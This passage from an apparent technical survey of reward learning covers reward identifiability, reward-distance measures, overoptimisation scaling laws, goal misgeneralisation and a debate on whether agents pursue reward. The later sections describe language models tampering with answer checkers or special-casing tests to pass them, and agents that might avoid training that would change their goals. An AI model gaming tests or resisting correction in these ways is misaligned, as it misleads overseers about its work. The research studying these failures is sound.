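1. Fit the follower's reward to all the responses so far.
2. Choose the policy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty most.
3. Observe one response to that policy.

The calculation in the second step gives most weight to uncertainty that affects how the follower responds. With enough observations, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observations after the warm-up, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. In the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on K by more than logarithmic factors.

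The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards and with how reliably the follower picks the best option. A very reliable poacher almost never makes the revealing mistake. In practice, the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

In a simulated anti-poaching task, averaged over 50 runs, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including some that had the advantage of watching both sides play an equilibrium that a real ranger wouldn't know. However, the simulated poachers chose exactly as the algorithm assumes, with noise of a known size. The theory also covers only repeated one-shot decisions, and Bergerault and colleagues leave games with several steps as an open problem.

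### How bad is the worst case?

The counterexamples behind the theorem about transition functions need very large rewards when the environment changes only slightly. Suppose we know that the rewards for a stairs delivery and a fall both lie between −20 and 20. If the chance of a fall rises from 20% to 21%, the average reward for taking the stairs can change by at most 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so the stairs still beat the ramp under every reward function that fits the demonstrations. If the chance rises to 50% instead, the average can change by as much as 0.3 × 40 = 12, and the stairs are no longer guaranteed to beat the ramp. This argument assumes a cap on rewards, which is usually a mild assumption.

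Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as worst-case and outline a more probabilistic one. If the true reward is probably simple, or probably zero in most places, and the algorithm favours rewards of that kind, it may have a high probability of learning a reward close to the true one. This depends on the preference being right. For example, one setting of Ng and Russell's criteria produced a very simple reward function, which gave the courier 10 for a stairs delivery and nothing for anything else. Under that function, the courier climbs the stairs unless it is certain to fall.

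A better solution is to use data that distinguish a fall from a delivery. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a reward learned from enough noisy comparisons of clips carries over to new transition probabilities and new discount factors, as long as the new environment contains no new kinds of step. A reward learned from comparisons of whole trajectories carries over to new transition probabilities, such as those of a wet staircase, but not to a new discount factor, because some potential shaping doesn't affect those comparisons. Skalse and Abate show that potential shaping and positive scaling are exactly the changes that preserve all preferences between lotteries over trajectories with the same starting state. A reward learned up to these two changes therefore works under any transition function.

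### Watching people in more than one place

Demonstrations can also rule out R2 if they come from several buildings. An operator with reward R1 takes the stairs in a building where 20% of climbs fail, but takes the ramp in a second building where 30% of climbs fail. Under R2, the stairs would be worth 6.5 in the second building, so an operator with that reward would have climbed them.

A Boltzmann-rational operator reveals more. Set the reward for waiting to zero. The operator's choices in the first building show that the ramp is worth 5 and the stairs 6, and in a building where half the climbs fail they show that the stairs are worth 0:

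0.8 × delivery + 0.2 × fall = 6

0.5 × delivery + 0.5 × fall = 0

The only solution is 10 for a delivery and −10 for a fall, which is R1. The theorem concerns data from a single environment, so this doesn't contradict it. We need two different chances of falling because there are two possible outcomes. An action with five possible outcomes would need five suitably different buildings.

In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a version of this idea called "repeated inverse reinforcement learning". Their agent acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent does something they wouldn't have done. The aim is to keep such cases rare. A courier could learn about wet floors this way, but only after some falls.

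For rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out when two environments are enough. They assume that the experts in both have the same reward and maximise causal entropy. Any wrong reward function that explains both experts must then differ from the true one by potential shaping in each environment, possibly with different potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂:

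γE₁[Φ₁(s')] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s')] − Φ₂(s) for every state s and action a,

where E₁ and E₂ average over next states in the two environments. If only constant potentials solve these equations, the two experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant, which is harmless in a task that never ends. An analyst who knows both transition functions can check this by computing the rank of a matrix.

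The condition assumes that we know the experts' policies exactly. With limited data, two buildings that differ slightly may still be too similar for us to estimate the rewards accurately. If 20% of climbs fail in one and 21% in the other, the gap between the rewards for a delivery and a fall is 100 times the difference between the average rewards for taking the stairs in the two buildings. An error of 0.1 in the second average could then change the estimated reward for a fall from −10 to −18. If half the climbs fail in the second building, the same error changes the estimate only to about −10.3.

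In a 2024 paper on the transferability of learned rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments differ, rather than whether they meet a yes-or-no condition. For each environment, they take the set of reward changes that can't be detected from demonstrations there, and they measure the angles between these sets. They prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments give a reward that transfers to any transition function. They also give conditions under which a single expert is enough for small changes to the transition function. This is possible because their rewards don't depend on the next state, which rules out successor redistribution.

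### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine tried to get transfer from one environment by restricting the reward. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's, and trains the robot to produce steps that look like the expert's. The classifier's score for a step has a fixed form:

f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The aim is for g to become the reward and for h to absorb the potential shaping. According to Kang, if the robot matches the expert perfectly and the classifier is flexible enough, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is the expert's advantage. The method then works if there is only one way to split that advantage into a reward and a potential.

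Suppose the true reward also depends only on the state, and each action has one certain result. Write Δ for the difference between h and the expert's value function, and δ for the difference between g and the true reward. Then

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0 for every possible step from s to s'.

If two actions in the same state lead to different next states, Δ must be equal in those next states, because the rest of the equation is the same for both actions. When such links connect all the states, Δ is the same constant c everywhere, and g equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)c. In simulated tests, Fu and colleagues successfully used rewards learned this way to retrain an agent after a maze's wall had moved or after a four-legged robot had lost the use of two legs.

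Kang shows that each condition matters. If the reward may also depend on the action, potential shaping is undetectable again. If the links leave the states in separate groups, each group can have its own constant. If actions have uncertain results, Δ only needs to have the same average after every action, which is true of many non-constant functions.

The courier example fails this last condition. Even if each outcome has its own state and the reward is placed there, one building still provides only two facts about four rewards, so the learned reward for a fall can be as high as before. Restricting the reward to states doesn't help when wrong reward functions also satisfy the restriction.

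### Moving a learned reward in practice

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) build on these results. They assume a reward that depends on state and action, an expert who maximises causal entropy in a source environment, and a target environment with different transitions, discounting or noise. To get a single reward function, they fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for example by setting the reward for waiting to zero. They then ask how best to estimate the target policy from limited data.

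If the reward is estimated first and then used for planning as though it were exact, any error in solving the source equations carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of that error. Halving the error then more than halves its remaining effect. Other errors remain, such as those from estimating the transitions in the target environment. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

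With unlimited data the two approaches give the same answer, so solving the equations together reduces sampling error but not the ambiguity. Only fixing the average rewards removes the ambiguity, and the learned reward transfers only if those fixed values are correct. In the two-parcel example, suppose an analyst correctly fixes the reward for handing over the small parcel at 6 but wrongly assumes that delivering the large one earns nothing. From demonstrations with γ = 0.5, the analyst then infers exactly the shaped reward in the table, and a robot using that reward with γ = 0.9 hands over the wrong parcel.

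## How close must a learned reward function be to the true one?

A learned reward function almost never ranks all policies exactly as the true one does. Raising R1's reward for a ramp delivery from 5 to 5.1 changes the ranking, though such a small error hardly seems dangerous. To tell harmless errors from harmful ones, we need to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

Ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two rewards across all outcomes, is a poor measure of how close two reward functions are. R1 and its double rank all policies identically, yet they are 15 apart. The distance between R1/1,000 and −R1/1,000 is only 0.03, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

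Researchers have more often trained a policy on the learned reward and scored it with the true one. This takes a lot of computation and tests the learned reward in only one environment. If the policy does badly, the cause may be the training rather than the reward.

### Removing shaping and scale

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed comparing the reward functions directly. Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

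C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where A is a random action and S and S' are random states, all drawn independently. Suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ. A higher Φ(s) lowers the first term, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. The γR(s', A, S') term cancels Φ(s') in the same way, and the last term takes care of the constant that remains.

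The second step removes scale. EPIC takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen spread of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. A small distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward:

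regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution underrepresents the transitions optimal policies make. If a transition accounts for 1% of the coverage distribution but an optimal policy makes it half the time at some step, K is at least 50. The bound holds for any transition function, as long as K is large enough for the policies that are optimal under that function.

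The bound is also very loose. With K = 50, γ = 0.9 and rewards the size of R1's, the distance must be below about 0.000008 to guarantee a regret below 1. The bound grows with ‖R‖, which can be huge even when the choice of policy makes little difference. Adding 1,000 to all four of the courier's rewards changes no decision but makes the bound over 130 times larger.

EPIC also has a practical problem with learned rewards. It draws S and S' independently, so the reward model has to score impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Its scores for these steps are arbitrary because it was never trained on them. DARD, the distance introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022), instead draws the next states from a model of the environment. It otherwise follows EPIC's two steps.

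In a simulated robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward model trained on reward values with one trained on preferences. Policies trained on the first model earned 82.3 on average, and policies trained on the second earned 32.8. Measured on transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the second model (0.165) than for the first (0.182), while the DARD distance ranked them correctly (0.050 for the first and 0.064 for the second). DARD works poorly when all nearby steps have almost the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. It also has no regret bound.

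### Removing everything that doesn't affect the ordering

Neither distance removes successor redistribution, so both treat R1 and R2 as different even in the building where they rank all policies identically. STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes it as well. One version starts with any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and computes

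c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') − V^π(s) + γV^π(s')], the average being over next states s'.

Averaging over next states removes successor redistribution, and the value terms remove potential shaping. The next step divides the result by its length to remove scale, and the last step measures the distance between the two standardised reward functions.

For the courier, V^π at the entrance is just the average value of the three actions, 3.67 under both R1 and R3:

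| | Stairs | Ramp | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, average rewards | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| After subtracting 3.67 | 2.33 | 1.33 | −3.67 |
| After dividing by the length, 4.55 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.81 |
| R3, average rewards | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| After the same two steps | 0.51 | −0.81 | 0.29 |

The standardised rewards for the ramp and for waiting each differ by 1.10, so the Euclidean distance between the two reward functions is 1.56. Halving this to put it on a scale from 0 to 1 gives 0.78, which is large for two reward functions with the same optimal policy.

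Here are the distances for several pairs, with a coverage distribution for EPIC that tries each action equally often:

| Pair | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R1 doubled | 0 | 0 |
| R1 and R2, one climb in five fails | 0.67 | 0 |
| R1 and R2, half the climbs fail | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| R1 and R3, one climb in five fails | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| R1 and its negative | 1 | 1 |

DARD gives the same figures as EPIC here, because the job ends after one step. EPIC places R3 closer to R1 than it places R2, although R2, unlike R3, is harmless in the training building. That ordering is reasonable for someone who doesn't know where the robot will work, since R2 is dangerous on wet stairs. STARC can only be calculated for a particular environment, so a developer who knows the robot is moving should calculate it with the new building's transition function.

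### Bounding regret from both sides

Skalse and Abate's theorem on policy orderings implies that the STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically. For larger distances there is a guarantee about any change of policy that looks acceptable under the learned reward. Write J for the true return and Ĵ for the learned one. If Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁), then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × distance,

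where U is a constant that depends on the environment and on the version of STARC. This covers every pair of policies, including those that training passes through on its way to an optimum. It also measures the loss against the range of returns that the agent can actually achieve, so adding 1,000 to every reward makes no difference.

There is also a matching lower bound. For any two reward functions, some pair of policies has a loss of at least a constant times the distance between the functions, though this constant is smaller than the one in the upper bound. To see why both bounds hold, it helps to picture the courier's policies as a triangle with "always stairs", "always ramp" and "always wait" at the corners. The return under each reward function rises fastest in one direction across the triangle, and the standardised reward gives that direction.

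If the two directions are nearly the same, a step that doesn't lower the learned return can lower the true return only a little, which gives the upper bound. If there is any angle between them, some step lowers the true return without changing the learned return, and the drop grows with the angle, which gives the lower bound. In longer tasks, occupancy measures take the place of points in the triangle.

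The angle between R1 and R3 is 102 degrees. A robot that takes the stairs five times in six, and otherwise the ramp, scores 5.83 under R1 and 5 under R3. Always waiting also scores 5 under R3, but 0 under R1. In the worst case, a search that accepts ties under R3 could therefore switch to always waiting and lose 97% of what the robot could achieve under R1.

The reward function that gives 5.1 for a ramp delivery is only 0.0083 from R1. When R1 is the courier's true reward, U is about 2.14, so the loss is at most 2.14 × 6 × 0.0083, or about 0.11. The largest actual loss is 0.1, which occurs when the courier switches from taking the stairs 85% of the time and otherwise waiting to always taking the ramp. So this error is harmless, even though it changes the ordering.

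Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and rewards depend only on the state, all policies have the same expected return and errors in the learned reward function cause no regret. STARC avoids this problem because it is defined for a specific environment. In this one, it reduces all such reward functions to zero, so the distance between them is zero.

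Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC. In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. In a robot-arm task, the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reward function and its exact opposite. The estimates still ranked five hand-written reward functions sensibly, but a regret bound requires the actual distance.

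All these distances also require the true reward, which is rarely available outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest that developers could still compare learned reward functions with one another and trust those that several methods agree on. This helps only if the methods don't share a mistake.

### Which proxies can be hacked?

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies π and π' with

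J(π) < J(π') and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π'),

so that moving from π' to π improves the proxy score and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the two reward functions are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, an unhackable pair must have the same policy ordering, unless one of the two gives every policy the same return.

The earlier proxy, which gives a reward of 1 for a stairs delivery and 0.5 for a ramp delivery, shows why. Consider robots that sometimes take the stairs and otherwise wait. Under R1, such a robot ties with "always ramp" if it takes the stairs 83.3% of the time. Under the proxy, it ties at 62.5%. Any robot between these two figures scores higher than "always ramp" under the proxy but lower under R1. This disagreement disappears only if the two ties occur at the same percentage, and if ties coincide for every policy, the two reward functions order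 all policies the same way.

The same result holds if we count only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, but it fails for finite sets of policies. For example, if the courier had to pick one action and always take it, the proxy above would be unhackable, because it ranks stairs, ramp and waiting in the right order.

Simplifying a reward function is risky. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

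The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a possible loss of 0.1 the same as a possible loss of everything, and it applies whether or not training would find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

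This definition fits how designers choose rewards. In a traffic simulation, they might reward average speed when they want shorter commutes, because the two go together when people drive normally. The definition also excludes the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call a hacked proxy, and it doesn't count a mediocre result as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to state its guarantee.

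### Low error, high regret

Suppose the true penalty for a fall is 50, so that the stairs are worth −2, the ramp 5 and waiting 0, and the proxy is R1. Until now a cautious operator has driven the courier, taking the ramp 60% of the time, waiting 39% of the time and taking the stairs 1% of the time. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.95 over the operator's actions. But a robot that optimises the proxy always takes the stairs and scores −2, while the operator averaged 2.98.

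Ordinary tests would miss this because the proxy's average error on the operator's data is only 0.08. The proxy is wrong by 8 about the stairs and right about everything else, yet the robot's regret is 7, the largest possible. If the operator had taken the stairs once in a thousand trips, the average error would have been 0.008 and the regret would still have been 7. However small we require the average error to be, a reward function can meet that requirement on some data and still lead to the worst policy.

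If the data is fixed, a small enough error guarantees low regret. When every action makes up at least 1% of the data, the regret is at most 100 times the average error, so an error below 0.01 would keep the courier's regret below 1. But a language model has so many possible responses that nearly all of them make up a negligible share of the data, which makes this kind of guarantee too loose to be useful.

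Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. It also moves the policy away from the data on which the reward model was found to be accurate. Zhu and colleagues proved a related result in 2023, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Even when the estimated reward converges to the true one, a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward for behaviour the data cover poorly, succeeds if the data cover good behaviour well enough.

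The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Here is what it does for the courier, with the operator as the base policy and β as the weight of the penalty:

| β | Takes the stairs | Return under the proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.78 | 4.58 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.02 | 4.68 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 5.11 | 4.23 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 5.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 6.00 | −1.98 |

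A moderate penalty is very useful because the robot learns to stop waiting, where the proxy is reliable, before it learns to take the stairs, where the proxy is wrong. With a weak penalty, the true return falls sharply while the proxy return keeps rising, so a developer who sees only the proxy column can't tell where to stop.

*Correlated Proxies* argues for a different penalty, the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy shifts to behavior that was rare under the base policy. If a policy switches entirely to an action that the operator took 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the χ² divergence is 99. The χ² divergence also limits how much the proxy's average error can change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most the error's standard deviation on the base policy's data times the square root of the divergence.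 For the courier, this limit is 0.796 × √99 = 7.92, which is exactly how much the average error changes, from 0.08 to 8.

Comparing occupancy measures also detects small changes in action that lead to new states over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* proves that a suitable penalty on the difference in occupancy measures guarantees an improvement in true return, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language-model training, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one. But the guarantee depends on knowing how strong the correlation is, and measuring that requires some access to the true reward.

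### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation in language models follows the same rise and fall as in the courier's table. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first careful measurements. Because human judgements would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

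They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score then followed

d(a − b × d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted for each set-up. In the first formula the score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

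Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls after its peak, because well-behaved noise should make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never drop.

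In these experiments the KL penalty had only the effect of stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The courier's penalty has the same limitation, since it determines how far the robot goes towards the stairs but can't correct the reward the proxy assigns to them. Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, don't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

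Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues (2026) propose one. In their model, response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average, which grows very slowly. A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

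√(the smaller of log M and K).

So a developer should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The gain grows slowly, since doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and a reward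 model again stood in for people.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Reward-model benchmarks usually report how often a model picks the better of two responses. The courier's proxy, R1, would do well on such a benchmark. If we draw pairs of different actions from the operator's record, R1 picks the truly better one 96% of the time, because nearly all the pairs compare the ramp with waiting. The benchmark would reveal the problem only if more of its pairs included the stairs.

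Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. But their reward models all had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of data, so they may have made similar mistakes.

The pattern doesn't hold between models trained in different ways. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, for example, InfoRM was almost as accurate as the standard reward model but produced a much worse policy. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores, and Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that too narrow a spread can slow training.

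A more informative test would use responses that the reward model has selected. A developer can have the language model write a thousand responses to each prompt, take the one with the highest score, and ask people whether it is really better than a typical response. In the courier example, this test would select the stairs at once. The new comparisons can also be used for training, as in Christiano and colleagues' original loop, so that the data cover the responses the policy moves towards, where the reward model is least reliable.

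## Does a trained agent pursue the reward function it was trained on?

A reward function influences an agent only through the situations that come up in training. The courier's training buildings all had their stairs on the left, so the reward doesn't determine whether it will take the stairs or go left in a building where the stairs are elsewhere, which depends instead on how the courier learns.

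### How the learner breaks the tie

Suppose the courier gives each route a score,

score = u × (1 if the route is the stairs) + c × v × (1 if the route is on the left),

and chooses between the stairs and the ramp with Boltzmann probabilities. Training adjusts u and v, which both start at zero. The number c doesn't change. It describes how strongly the robot's sensors register "left" compared with "stairs".

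In the training buildings both labels belong to the same route, so each step of gradient training changes v by c times as much as u. If we stop when the courier takes the stairs 99% of the time, three otherwise identical robots behave like this:

| c | Takes the stairs in training | Takes the stairs when they are on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 94% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 6% |

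The reward function, the buildings and the training scores are the same in every row. In a real neural network, the architecture, input format and training algorithm together correspond to c. Researchers call their combined effect the network's inductive bias.

Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where reward functions can agree in every observed situation and differ elsewhere. Here, though, the learner has to resolve the ambiguity, and nobody sees how until the situation changes.

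### A coin at the end of every level

For the first demonstration in deep reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues adapted a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else is rewarded. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

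Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent remains competent but earns little of the reward it was trained on, because it acts as if it were optimising something else. An agent trained on a faulty reward function can instead score highly by that function, as the boat that circled the lagoon did.

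When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. In a maze with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

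"Reaching the end of the level" is too simple a description of the CoinRun agent's goal, because the agent's two networks learned from the same rewards but generalised differently. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how valuable each state is. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and they did not differ significantly with whether a coin was visible. An actor that pursued the states with the highest estimates would have stopped there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and carried on to the right all 114 times it reached it.

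In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training rewards were consistent with either goal.

An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In a game that rewarded opening chests, each chest required a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. The simulated bird's novelty bonus also gave more frequent feedback,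 but a designer had chosen it on purpose.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, they developed a test of whether a goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed rule does. They tried it on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 7% to a path that wandered at random after the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the behaviour itself.

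### Does training make an agent want reward?

The CoinRun agent pursued something that was correlated with reward in training. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argues that we shouldn't expect an agent by default to pursue reward itself, by whatever means produces it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing its task to doing its task without getting reward.

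His argument is about what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each action changes the policy's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the return after taking action a in state s. The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward only determines how far the parameters move in that direction, and the policy needn't receive it as an input at all.

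Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot has never pressed the button, so training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner thinks it would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

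Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't show that they pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but most people care about other things. He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy assume much more exploration than a real agent can do, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

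He concludes that designers should ask which tendencies each reward would strengthen, rather than keep looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without giving it an explicit model of the environment to plan with.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Suppose a courier agent earns a reward of 6 for each delivery, but in one building in a hundred a faulty sensor gives a reward of 10 for a parcel left at the wrong door. An agent that pursues deliveries averages 6 per trip,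 while one that pursues reward and knows about the sensor averages 6.04. Reward-seeking has no such advantage in Turner's red-object example, because there both goals always lead to the same actions.

Christiano adds that the reward would have to match the task perfectly in practice for too little exploration to leave an agent pursuing the task, and he considers this an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gives human feedback as an example of a reward that doesn't match, because an AI system could almost always do slightly better by working out what the evaluator will rate highest.

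Steven Byrnes defends a weaker version of the claim, that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. If reward and task agree in the early examples, the agent may come to pursue the task. By the time it meets cases where the two differ, it may be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change its goal. He also notes that training often includes a penalty on complicated solutions, which could outweigh a small gain in reward. In the courier's case, the penalty for learning about sensors could outweigh the extra 0.04 per trip.

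Others dispute the essay's scope. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Restricting the essay's claim to model-free methods also may not exclude planning, since a network trained that way can learn to plan inside its own computations, and it could be planning for reward.

The CoinRun results support Turner's claim that an agent's goal can't be inferred directly from its training reward. They don't support the stronger prediction that capable agents won't become reward optimisers, because the CoinRun agent had no way to get reward except by reaching the coin. Cheating on software tests doesn't show whether a model is a reward optimiser either, since a model that extracts the expected answers may be trying to earn reward or may only have learned to make tests pass. To tell the difference, one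 would have to offer it reward for leaving the tests failing.

### The same answers under different instructions

A language model's training situation includes the instructions in its prompt. Several recent experiments show that changing these instructions can change what the model learns from the same responses. Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, so the choice of which responses to include effectively acts as the reward.

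*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that open-weight models could learn to cheat from fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples showed cheating. In its environment, a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer. The proxy reward is for passing the check and the true reward is for getting the mathematics right, so researchers can count exactly how often the two differ.

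Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed even that 1%. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack. They generated solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, using a language model to filter them and checking by hand, which left 146 examples. Then they fine-tuned the model on these in two ways:

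| Instruction when generating solutions | Instruction during fine-tuning | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests, even by special-casing | The same | Fell |
| Pass the tests, even by special-casing | Left out | Rose |

The final answers were honest in both cases. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, and only the instruction differed.

The explanation is probably the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer, which was also part of the training data. Half of these passages mentioned a test, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The model already reasoned this way when it was given the instruction, so it had little to learn from them. Such reasoning was unusual without the instruction, so the model learned to do more of it, and on new problems the reasoning sometimes ended in a hack.

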